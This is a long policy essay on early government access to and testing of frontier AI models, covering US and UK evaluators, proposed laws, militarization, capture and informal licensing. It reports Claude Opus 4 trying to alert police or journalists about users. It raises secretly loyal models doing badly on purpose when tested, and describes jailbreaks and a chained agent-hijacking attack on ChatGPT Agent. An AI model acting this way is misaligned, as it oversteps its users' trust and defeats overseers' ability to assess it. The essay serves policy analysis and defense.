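OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, proposes turning the US center into the world's leading evaluator of frontier models. Congress would make the center permanent, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. The center would also get faster hiring, access to classified computers and help from agencies with weapons expertise. OpenAI wants it to prioritize measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, because policymakers have no reliable way to measure this.

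The center would need much more money for this. Transformer put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Egan and colleagues recommend $59.2 million a year, about 0.05% of American private investment in AI in 2024. When they wrote, the highest salary in NIST's AI evaluation budget was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for jobs on its evaluation team. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the center, but a spending ceiling has limited a narrower bill to $20 million.

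Republican Senator Ted Budd defended the center in June 2026, after reports that the administration had told it to stop publishing its findings. In a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the center work alongside the agency and publish where possible. His main example is the center's research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helps American companies avoid unsafe Chinese products. That example supports publication more than early access, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

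Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, sees civilian testing as a protection for companies. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes Ball's view that the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing regime is to use a civilian agency that does mostly unclassified work. An open process is presumably harder to abuse because a company that gets an unfair result can show it to courts, rivals and the press.

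### A head start for defenders

Supporters who argue on security grounds stress that much of the relevant knowledge is secret. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) notes that the government has non-public information about its adversaries' cyber capabilities and tactics. A civilian tester may discover that a model can break into a certain program, but only someone with access to classified information is likely to know whether a foreign intelligence service can already do the same. CNAS uses this point to argue for a stronger US center that works with the NSA, while others conclude that the security agencies need direct access to the models.

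The main reason advocates give for early access is timing. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy who sits on the board of the research organisation RAND, called the first mover's advantage in cyberspace "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A country that gets a new capability first can repair its own systems before others attack them. Danzig also mentioned planting exploits in an opponent's software to deter it from attacking, a use that advocates of defence tend to leave out.

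The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) proposes that selected teams receive each new model for defensive use at or shortly before its release. Candidates include CISA, the NSA, US Cyber Command, the Energy Department's laboratories, the FBI's cyber staff and some operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies already continuously monitor some frequently updated software instead of approving each version from scratch, and the foundation wants the same for AI models.

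The foundation opposes giving unreleased models to the whole government at once, because this would slow purchasing and expose the models to theft. It cites reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos through an outside vendor. It also rejects strict licensing. It wants agencies to use the models, and it doubts that the 30 days in Trump's order will keep them ready. A model may find a flaw in minutes, but a hospital or power company can need weeks to test and install the fix.

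The concern that officials have worse tools than the public also motivated NSPM-11, and companies have reasons to share it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presents government testing as a route to faster adoption. He notes that officials were already testing models before they had finished the rules for doing so, and argues that a consistent process would help get the models to agencies, allies and infrastructure operators. OpenAI sells to all three, so this is a commercial argument as well as a security one.

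### Access required by law

Voluntary access works best when it has few downsides for a company, and Egan and colleagues expect it to weaken as the downsides grow. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when test prompts encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to outsiders such as the police or journalists. The company drew criticism, although later tests found similar behaviour in several rivals' models. By looking for the problem and reporting it, Anthropic made its own model seem the riskiest. Egan and colleagues also mention a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer not to work with the government on weapons tests, because of possible liability and regulation.

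CNAS finds signs of competitive pressure elsewhere. Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledge in their safety frameworks that they might forgo a precaution if competitors did not take it. In 2024, METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview and was still finding ways to improve the model's performance when they ended. This is evidence of haste, but not of companies turning government testers away. Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 is a better example of voluntary access failing when it mattered, though the likely cause was pressure from Washington.

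CNAS concludes that Congress should give a government body the right to "undertake or compel evaluations" of frontier models, with safeguards for intellectual property and due process. Biden's reporting rules had left companies to decide how thoroughly to test.

#### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much tougher measure in September 2025. The announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), said that AI's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported".

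The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require anyone developing a model with more than 10^26 training operations to take part in an Energy Department program of classified testing. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day for any violation.

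Testers would look for loss of control, deception of human operators, use as a weapon by adversaries, and threats to critical infrastructure. They would also consider harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. The department would have to draw up options, "including potential nationalization", for managing superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

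The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated could release a model that did badly on the tests. But it sets no deadline for the tests, so officials who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for material they considered necessary.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomes the bill as a first step. MIRI believes that superintelligence threatens everyone even before a company uses it, so it criticises the senators for not requiring disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. The release ban does have this gap, because the bill defines deployment as giving a model to someone outside the company. The duty to supply information might cover these earlier stages, but only if officials knew what to ask for.

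#### What the companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both support compulsory testing. In September, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated development of AI requires "more than voluntary commitments". The companies differ on what should happen after a bad result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) details several ways lawmakers could block or deter dangerous releases.

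| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | More than 10^26 training operations | The most capable ones | More than 10^25 training operations, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year |
| Tester | Energy Department | US center | Independent evaluator, perhaps a government agency later |
| If the model does badly | Developer may still release it | Developer may still release it, but must publish the findings and its response | Agency may seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on models already in use |
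| If the test is late | No rule | Developer may release after a legal deadline | Agency may act if the required evaluation is missing |

Under OpenAI's rule for late tests, a developer could release its model without penalty if the center were too busy to finish in time, so the strength of the duty depends on the center's budget. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strict as its own proposals.

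Under Anthropic's plan, the government might not get early access at first. The developer would hire an evaluator to examine its most capable models and publish a review. The agency would work mainly from the resulting documents.

A law that forces a company to hand over a model cannot easily make the company's engineers help testers get the best performance from it. A company that expects the test results to be used in court may supply only what the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that voluntary work with the American and British testing bodies exposed weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks.

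Egan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping access voluntary for now while preparing a plan to compel it. Officials would need to know when voluntary access had failed, which is difficult if a company hides its problems. Egan and colleagues also recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, which would help officials find out.

### What national security reports recommend

Several reports on AI and national security recommend early access, but some ask for a different kind of access and others leave it out. Both CNAS reports recommend it, as does *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a RAND report by Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), makes a more general recommendation.

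*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes a different approach, as does the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024, the commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025).

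| Report | Who should have access | To what | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | A body chosen by Congress, such as the Commerce Department | Frontier models that meet set criteria, by compulsion if necessary | Developers judge their own risks under commercial pressure |
| Egan and colleagues | US center, with help from specialist agencies | Models before release | Their abilities will soon spread |
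| Rosen and Covino | US center | Internal models as well as those meant for release | Companies may never release their strongest models |
| Hodgson and colleagues | Government in general | AI expertise and access, not specifically unreleased models | Officials must decide how to respond to AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No one, in the main recommendations | None | They rely on deterrence, control of chips and protection of weights |
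| US-China commission | The government, through its own program | A model built under that program | The United States is in a race for AGI |

Other RAND work explains why officials might want to check a company's statements themselves. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the Senate what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to one million top programmers. Officials who could not examine the model would have to rely on the company's account.

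RAND has also run crisis exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one about a race with China, in which an American company asks for government support and the players have to judge its technical claims. Independent testing is a check on such claims, because a company has reason to exaggerate what its model can do when it seeks help and to play it down when it faces regulation.

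Rosen and Covino point out that existing agreements appear to cover only models that companies plan to release. A developer could keep its strongest model for its own research and never trigger a test. The Hoover Institution's (2024) chapter on open weights includes a section on "the necessity of independent risk evaluation before release." The White House left open models out of its August 2026 framework.

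Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, to keep chips and model weights from terrorists, and to strengthen their own economies and armies. Much of this strategy concerns foreign projects, which an agreement with an American company would not reveal. The commission's program would make access agreements largely unnecessary, because the government would be involved from the start.

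The three reports that recommend early testing are not fully independent of each other, since two come from the same think tank and all three would assign the work to the Commerce Department or its center. They are good evidence that specialists see a gap in the government's knowledge, but weaker evidence that officials would make good use of what they learned.

### Is early access worth having in any future?

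In January 2026, members of Congress and outside experts met to discuss "no-regrets" actions on advanced AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Such actions are worth taking however the technology develops. They appeal because the pace of progress towards AGI and its consequences are so uncertain, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* emphasises. Early access looks like a good candidate because information should be useful in most futures, although the strength of this case depends on which future occurs.

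#### Fast progress

Early warning is most valuable when models improve quickly. Rosen and Covino estimated in May 2026 that performance was doubling every four months and that China was seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If testers get a model 30 days before release, they have eight or nine months to prepare for an equivalent Chinese model.

But testing the model on release day would have given them seven or eight of those months. The extra month matters mainly for preventing misuse of the American model itself, because the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards before release.

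Fast progress also makes tests outdated sooner. At the rate Rosen and Covino give, performance would rise by about 19% during a 30-day review. The most important model might be one that the company uses only to develop its successors. OpenAI acknowledges that tests triggered by release may not give governments enough information, and proposes regular independent assessments that would cover internal use. In this scenario, the benefits of early access outweigh its drawbacks, but access needs to begin well before a release and continue between releases.

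#### Slow progress

If models improve slowly, most tests will find little new. Early access would still give the government trained staff, reliable methods and a record of earlier results, which would be hard to assemble in a crisis. Even the larger budgets proposed for the center are small compared with the industry's spending, so the government would lose little by paying for testing it turned out not to need.

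Companies might lose more from pre-release testing if AI progress slowed. A month's delay is harder to justify when each model resembles the last, and a fixed computing threshold would cover more ordinary models as computing became cheaper. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require Congress to approve any change to the threshold. CNAS suggests scheduled reviews or expiry dates for AI rules, which would limit this problem. Recent progress makes a slowdown look unlikely in the near term, but a permanent testing law should allow for one.

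#### A race with China

In a race with China, early access would give American defenders time to fix software flaws before Chinese models found them. How much this helps depends on whether stronger models find every vulnerability that weaker ones find, a question CNAS raises but doesn't answer. If they do, a country with the best model can find and repair whatever its rivals might exploit. Otherwise, rivals with weaker models could still find flaws that the defenders missed.

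The obvious drawback is lost time, but a thirty-day review need not shorten the country's lead by thirty days, which is about an eighth of the lead that Rosen and Covino describe. The developer can keep training its next model while officials test the current one. The delay mostly affects sales and the benefits of wider use, unless the government also restricts the company's own use of the model.

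Secret access could also make American AI companies more likely targets for sabotage, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that states will sabotage projects that threaten them. CNAS notes that work on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks overlaps with work on carrying them out, so a Chinese official who learns that the NSA has an unreleased model cannot tell whether the agency is testing it, repairing American software or preparing an attack. Early access probably still helps the United States in a race if the government protects the models well and keeps its reviews short.

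#### A government that abuses AI

Early access is hardest to defend if the government is the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A government with such aims could buy models after their release, so denying it early access would not stop it. But early access could give it versions with fewer safeguards and a chance to exploit software flaws before journalists or opposition groups could fix them. The government could also reward friendly companies with a place among the trusted partners.

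People would still gain something from the tests, since even an abusive government has reason to keep terrorists from making biological weapons. Whether this outweighs the harm depends on the form of access. The government gains little extra power if a civilian agency tests a model on the company's servers for a few weeks and publishes its findings, but much more if an intelligence agency holds the weights and works in secret.

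In the current American arrangement, a civilian center tests models while other agencies decide internally which ones are covered, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The public could therefore come to regret some forms of early access, because they give officials a secret head start.

### What the case assumes about the state

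The argument for civilian oversight assumes that test results influence decisions, and events in 2026 give reason to doubt that they do. Transformer reports that the US center appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government took it off the market, and that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. Yet the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle for influence among White House officials, cabinet members, business leaders and former adviser David Sacks.

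The center also had little independence. In April, the White House removed its newly chosen head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. A permanent legal basis would make such interference harder. Transformer reported that the center was likely to have a "crucial" role in the new testing standards, but no law requires the president's advisers to listen to it.

Danzig's argument shows why agencies might not always use defenders' head start to repair software, as its supporters assume they will. An exploit planted in an opponent's system is useful only while the flaw it relies on stays open, and Americans often run the same software. An agency that wants to keep the exploit has a reason not to tell the people who could fix the flaw, including the hospitals and power companies that the head start is supposed to protect.

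The case for compulsory access also depends on binding limits on officials. The options Anthropic lists include making the agency go to court before it can penalise a developer, limiting it to a list of specific violations, and requiring it to treat companies with similar models equally. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains none of these protections. It lets the Energy Department demand a model's weights for the testing program but does not expressly forbid the department to use them for anything else.

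## The case against close ties between AI companies and the state

Many critics of early access accept that someone should test AI models, but they worry that companies and officials will come to share secrets, staff, contracts and favours. This entanglement can make both sides less independent. The critics fear that agencies will learn to use the models they test for attacks, that a few people will gain too much power, that testers will end up serving the companies, and that voluntary review will become a licensing requirement. Some want less contact between companies and the state, while others want companies to tell the state more.

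### Militarization

When an agency tests whether a model can break into a computer network, it also learns how to use the model to break into one. It can use the same prompts, software and records of successful attacks for a cyber operation as well as a safety report.

The temptation to keep software flaws secret for spying is older than AI, as Guariglia (2026) explained to a House subcommittee in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The NSA kept quiet about the flaw that its hacking tool EternalBlue exploited. Outsiders obtained the tool, and attackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

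Guariglia thinks AI strengthens the case for disclosing flaws, because others will find the same ones sooner as searching gets easier. That is probably right in the long run, but if an agency has the best model a month before anyone else, the flaws it finds are likely to stay secret for longer.

The NSA is also a customer for the models it assesses. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said of its access to models that "we're going to take advantage of that". DiMolfetta cites a New York Times report that the agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, partly to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. It is hard to say whether the agency was testing the model or preparing to use it.

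The Defense Department has even closer ties to the companies. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces. The companies may receive military test data and briefings on missions and threats, partly to inform the "development / release" of their technology. In return, they brief officials on how their frontier models perform and what is likely to come next. A later amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work inside combat commands.

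Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, object to what the tests leave out. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has crowded out debate about how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and targeting. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) add that general tests of ability can give military systems a "veneer of safety". A model that refuses to help an amateur make a pathogen may still mistake a school for a barracks. Khlaaf and West point out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general.

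The rules on government use of AI offer limited reassurance. Small Wars Journal notes that NSPM-11 bans unauthorised surveillance but creates no dedicated body or reporting requirement to enforce it. EPIC objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States.

The best reply is that the armed forces do not need early testing to get these models. Google and xAI signed their Pentagon contracts ten months before the US center announced testing agreements with them. Even if the government had no early access, the military could still buy each model on release. OpenAI told The Intercept that its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Those limits come from the terms of sale, whatever happens in testing. Defenders also have to understand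 attacks to stop them.

This reply works well for military use in general but less well for two features of early access. An agency that buys a model in the ordinary way does not get a month's head start, and it usually does not get a version with reduced safeguards. The objection is strongest where early access gives both to an agency with offensive duties.

### Concentration of power

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build models with secret loyalties. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and planning political strategy.

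Exclusive access is the danger most relevant to government testing. Forethought, a research group, expects access to narrow in two stages. First, rising costs leave fewer companies at the frontier, and one that automates its own research may pull far ahead. Then the leading company withholds its most dangerous models from the public and most of its staff, but the chief executive can demand access to them to speed up work, and a head of state can demand it for national security. Once AI systems do the research, fewer employees need to use the best models, so fewer could notice abuse.

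Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all this would require much more capable AI than existed then. But access is already selective in cybersecurity, where chosen organisations received Mythos first and officials now have a say in who the trusted partners are. No published rule would prevent the administration from secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

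Extra barriers to a model's release can increase the risks from its internal use, because they lengthen the period when only the company has the model. Helen Toner of CSET, quoted by the AI policy group Encode, says that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally.

Forethought itself supplies much of the reply, because it wants companies to disclose more to the state. They would report who is using their models, how much computing power those users have, and what the models can do, including models that never leave the company. The information would go to officials, legislators from every major party, AI safety institutes, independent auditors, and many of the company's employees. Forethought also suggests that regulators could require approval for certain dangerous projects. Keeping the government out would leave company executives as the only people with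 access, which is one of the outcomes Forethought fears.

The current American system falls well short of this standard. Every government office involved in Executive Order 14409's early-access scheme is in the executive branch, so involving several of them offers little protection against a president who controls them all. Congress has no guaranteed view of the results. British testing provides an outside check, but the White House was able to interrupt it in September 2026. Forethought also wants contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous uses, while NSPM-11 is meant to stop companies from switching off systems the military depends on.

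Sharing a dangerous model more widely is riskier, because each additional person with access could misuse it or let someone steal it. Forethought would therefore widely share models that are good at strategy, limit weapons research to a small group under several overseers, and give hacking abilities first to people protecting critical systems. Several parties would watch those defenders to make sure they repaired flaws instead of exploiting them. Sharing test results is much less risky than sharing the model, and would give legislators most of what they need.

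Testing might not reveal that a model is secretly loyal to the company's leaders. They could tell the model to do badly on purpose when outsiders test it. Auditors would need the training data, and ideally the code, to have a good chance of detecting the loyalty.

### Capture

Economists call a regulator "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI testers are vulnerable to this because they depend on AI companies for models, data and engineers' help. A tester who expects to need a company's help again has a reason to soften criticism of its current model.

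Khlaaf and West see a deeper kind of capture in AI companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide whether to accept it. In established safety engineering, the strictest standard allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have instead written their own safety frameworks, with unquantified promises such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe."

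The Pentagon contracts also have the companies forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. A government official sets the NSA's cyber threshold, which avoids that conflict, but the threshold is secret, so the public has no say in it either.

A government test can also lend a company the state's credibility. When the British institute announced a partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory in February 2025, Khlaaf warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial scrutiny could give AI systems a "clean chit" too early. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, similarly argues that a government certificate would create a false sense of security, because even developers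 with full access to their models cannot predict all their failures. The British institute refuses to issue certificates, but a company can still truthfully advertise that the government tested its model.

Established companies may benefit most, because it is easier to prepare for a review if you have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the August framework while open-source developers were largely left out, and that groups from both the left and the right wanted it published.

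Politicians can capture a testing body too. In November 2026, the US center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Critics of safety checks that aren't independent often cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In both crashes, software reacted to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) traces the problem to Boeing's decision to modify an old design to compete with a new Airbus. The Federal Aviation Administration could then certify the plane as a variant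 of the existing 737, which spared airlines expensive simulator training.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Boeing certified 96% of the plane's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

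According to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an official investigation in 2012 confirmed complaints by FAA staff that their managers were ignoring or overriding attempts to hold Boeing accountable. A congressional investigation later found that FAA managers had also overruled their engineers on the certification of the 737 MAX. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the agency to trust Boeing on matters it should have checked.

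AI developers likewise know their products better than the government does, and they gain by presenting a big change as a small one. They have this incentive wherever an agreement covers only "major" new models, as NIST's did in 2024.

Two differences from the Boeing case make AI testing look better. First, government AI testers design and run their own tests, whereas Boeing's employees did the FAA's work. The evaluators whom developers would hire under Anthropic's proposed law are more like Boeing's employees. Second, Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell the plane, so a captured FAA could let a dangerous aircraft into service. Developers don't legally need the US center's approval to release a model, so a captured center could mislead people about a model but could not authorise its release.

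The third difference makes AI look worse than aviation, because failures of oversight may be harder to identify. Aviation has detailed standards, and airliner crashes are obvious, so investigators could establish what Boeing and the FAA had done wrong. If a poor test missed an AI model's ability to help hackers, the victims of an attack might never learn that a model was involved.

Supporters can reply that without a dependent tester, there would often be no outside tester at all. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress restricted self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers, but it did not end cooperation between the FAA and Boeing. Secure public funding and assessors who take no money from developers could similarly make AI testing bodies more independent. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to choose trusted partners using published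 criteria based on what each organisation does, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

Testers that depend on a company for access do not always stay quiet about its models, either. UK AISI needs Anthropic's consent for access, yet it publicly described how Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software. Capture is a serious risk, but it justifies building testing bodies differently rather than doing without them.

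### Informal licensing

A proper licensing system restrains the government as well as the companies. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example. The law lists the grounds on which the FDA may reject a drug. The agency must explain its decision in writing, and the manufacturer can appeal, first within the agency and eventually in court.

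AI companies have none of these protections under the voluntary review. Ball wrote the essay after the government's June 2026 directive against two Anthropic models, and concluded that frontier developers now need an "explicit green light" in practice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get one. Ball has since joined OpenAI to work on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His new employer has an obvious interest in predictable rules, but critics with no such connection say much the same.

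In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". He thinks it is in some ways worse than an open one, because an informal process leaves little to challenge. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees that it amounts to licensing. On the day Trump signed the order, the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed its voluntary approach but warned that the review could still become a gatekeeping system that favoured established companies.

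This can happen without anyone ordering a company to cooperate. If the 30 days run out while officials and a developer still disagree about a fault, the order lets the developer release the model. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that developers, having watched the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, know they could face legal and financial retaliation. They also have business to protect. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that technology companies were proposing ways to keep federal contracts flowing as they worked with the White House on secret safety measures.

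Pre-release review also raises free speech concerns, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government require approval before publication, and AI models produce text. Londoño thinks this makes political retaliation more tempting, and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. Neither gives an example from a pre-release review.

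Delay is a weaker argument against the present system. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation, May 2026) cited the five to nine years that the FAA takes to review a new aircraft, whereas Trump's order allows 30 days. Not knowing what officials will do at the end of the 30 days is probably worse for most companies than the wait.

The administration denies running a licensing system. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said officials were choosing which organisations got new models. But it also cites a White House official who said the government does not approve private companies' releases.

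A better reply than the denial is that the government's power to punish a company comes from export controls, contracts and other tools it would have even without early access. According to the Brennan Center, the June directive apparently followed a tip from another company, not a government test. Ending the tests would therefore leave officials with the same powers but less knowledge of the models.

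Many critics would accept a formal law instead. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the order's main flaw is that the review is not mandatory. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but wants Congress to set clear limits on what officials can do.

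Companies and the public have to guess at the rules. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), one question still open in mid-October 2026 was whether the unpublished framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Four questions that divide the two sides

Supporters and critics of early access agree on a good deal. Few of them think companies should be the only judges of their own models, and few would trust officials with unlimited secret power. Their remaining disagreements come down to four questions, all of which are at least partly about facts:

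1. Do government tests make models safer? Supporters believe that testers find faults the developer missed, in time to fix them. Critics doubt that a short test by a dependent agency adds much, and worry that a good result makes people careless.
2. Does testing lead to military use? The armed forces buy frontier models anyway, so the dispute is about whether early testing gives them abilities, or influence over companies, that they would not get as ordinary customers.
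3. Does voluntary testing lead to control over release? Supporters think a company can still say no. Critics think the government's other powers make refusal too risky, and that test results give officials more reasons to use those powers.
4. Does secrecy defeat oversight? Some test questions would help an attacker if they became public. But if the results, the standards and the list of favoured partners are secret as well, outsiders may have no way to notice a bad test or an abuse of power.

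## Does testing before release make models safer?

Testing makes a model safer only if the testers find a fault the developer had missed and the developer then changes the model, its safeguards or its release plans. The timing of the fix also matters, because attackers can use a fault from the day of launch until the developer fixes it.

A test can be useful even if it doesn't make the model safer. For example, if a government confirms that a new model is very good at hacking, a bank may repair its systems sooner, which makes the bank safer.

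### Two joint tests in 2024

The American and British AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the company released it on October 22, 2024. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that the model was about as good at hacking as its rivals. US AISI set it 40 public hacking exercises. It solved 13, and the best of three comparison models solved 14. UK AISI used 47 exercises, 32 of them private. The new Claude solved 36% of those at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, and the best comparison model solved 29%.

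In biology, the model did about as well as the others on multiple-choice research questions, but usually much worse than human experts. When US AISI gave it software for analysing biological data, it sometimes beat the experts.

The most worrying results concerned safeguards. Most of the publicly available jailbreaks that US AISI tried got past the version it tested, and UK AISI could also routinely defeat the safeguards. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw "significant shortcomings" that raised alarming questions about safety standards. But the institutes said the weakness was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and Anthropic could have tried the public jailbreaks itself. The institutes did not report any change to the model or its safeguards before launch.

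The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5, 2024, with help from specialists at the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. According to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 18 of the 40 American hacking exercises, compared with 14 for the best comparison model, but it solved 36% of the British apprentice-level exercises, compared with 46% for the best comparison model. The version OpenAI supplied had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to build workarounds, and they warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. The institutes reported no change as a result of the tests.

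The same models scored differently in the two reports, which suggests that the measurements were rough. All four comparison models in the o1 test had also been in the Claude test, where none of them solved more than 36% of the British apprentice-level exercises. A month later, the best of the four solved 46% of what appears to be the same set. On American tasks that involved improving a machine-learning model, the upgraded Claude averaged 57% in the first report but at most 49% in the second. Luck or changes in the testers' setup probably explain these shifts, which are as large as most of the differences between models.

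### Faults that the companies fixed

The best evidence that government testing improves safety comes from 2025. In May, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which the institute attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The teams met about once a week.

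UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI fixed parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further. Towards the end of the testing, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked against the whole system, and they set off many warnings while developing it. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who did the same. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

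This case meets both parts of the standard. At least some of the work came before the launches, though OpenAI did not say how many of the fixes were made by then. OpenAI gave the testers advantages that criminals would not have, including versions without refusals, the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and accounts that it would not ban. Some of the faults would therefore have been much harder for an attacker to find.

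Staff at the US center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand how the system worked, but they attacked the product after its release. They found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. Then they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

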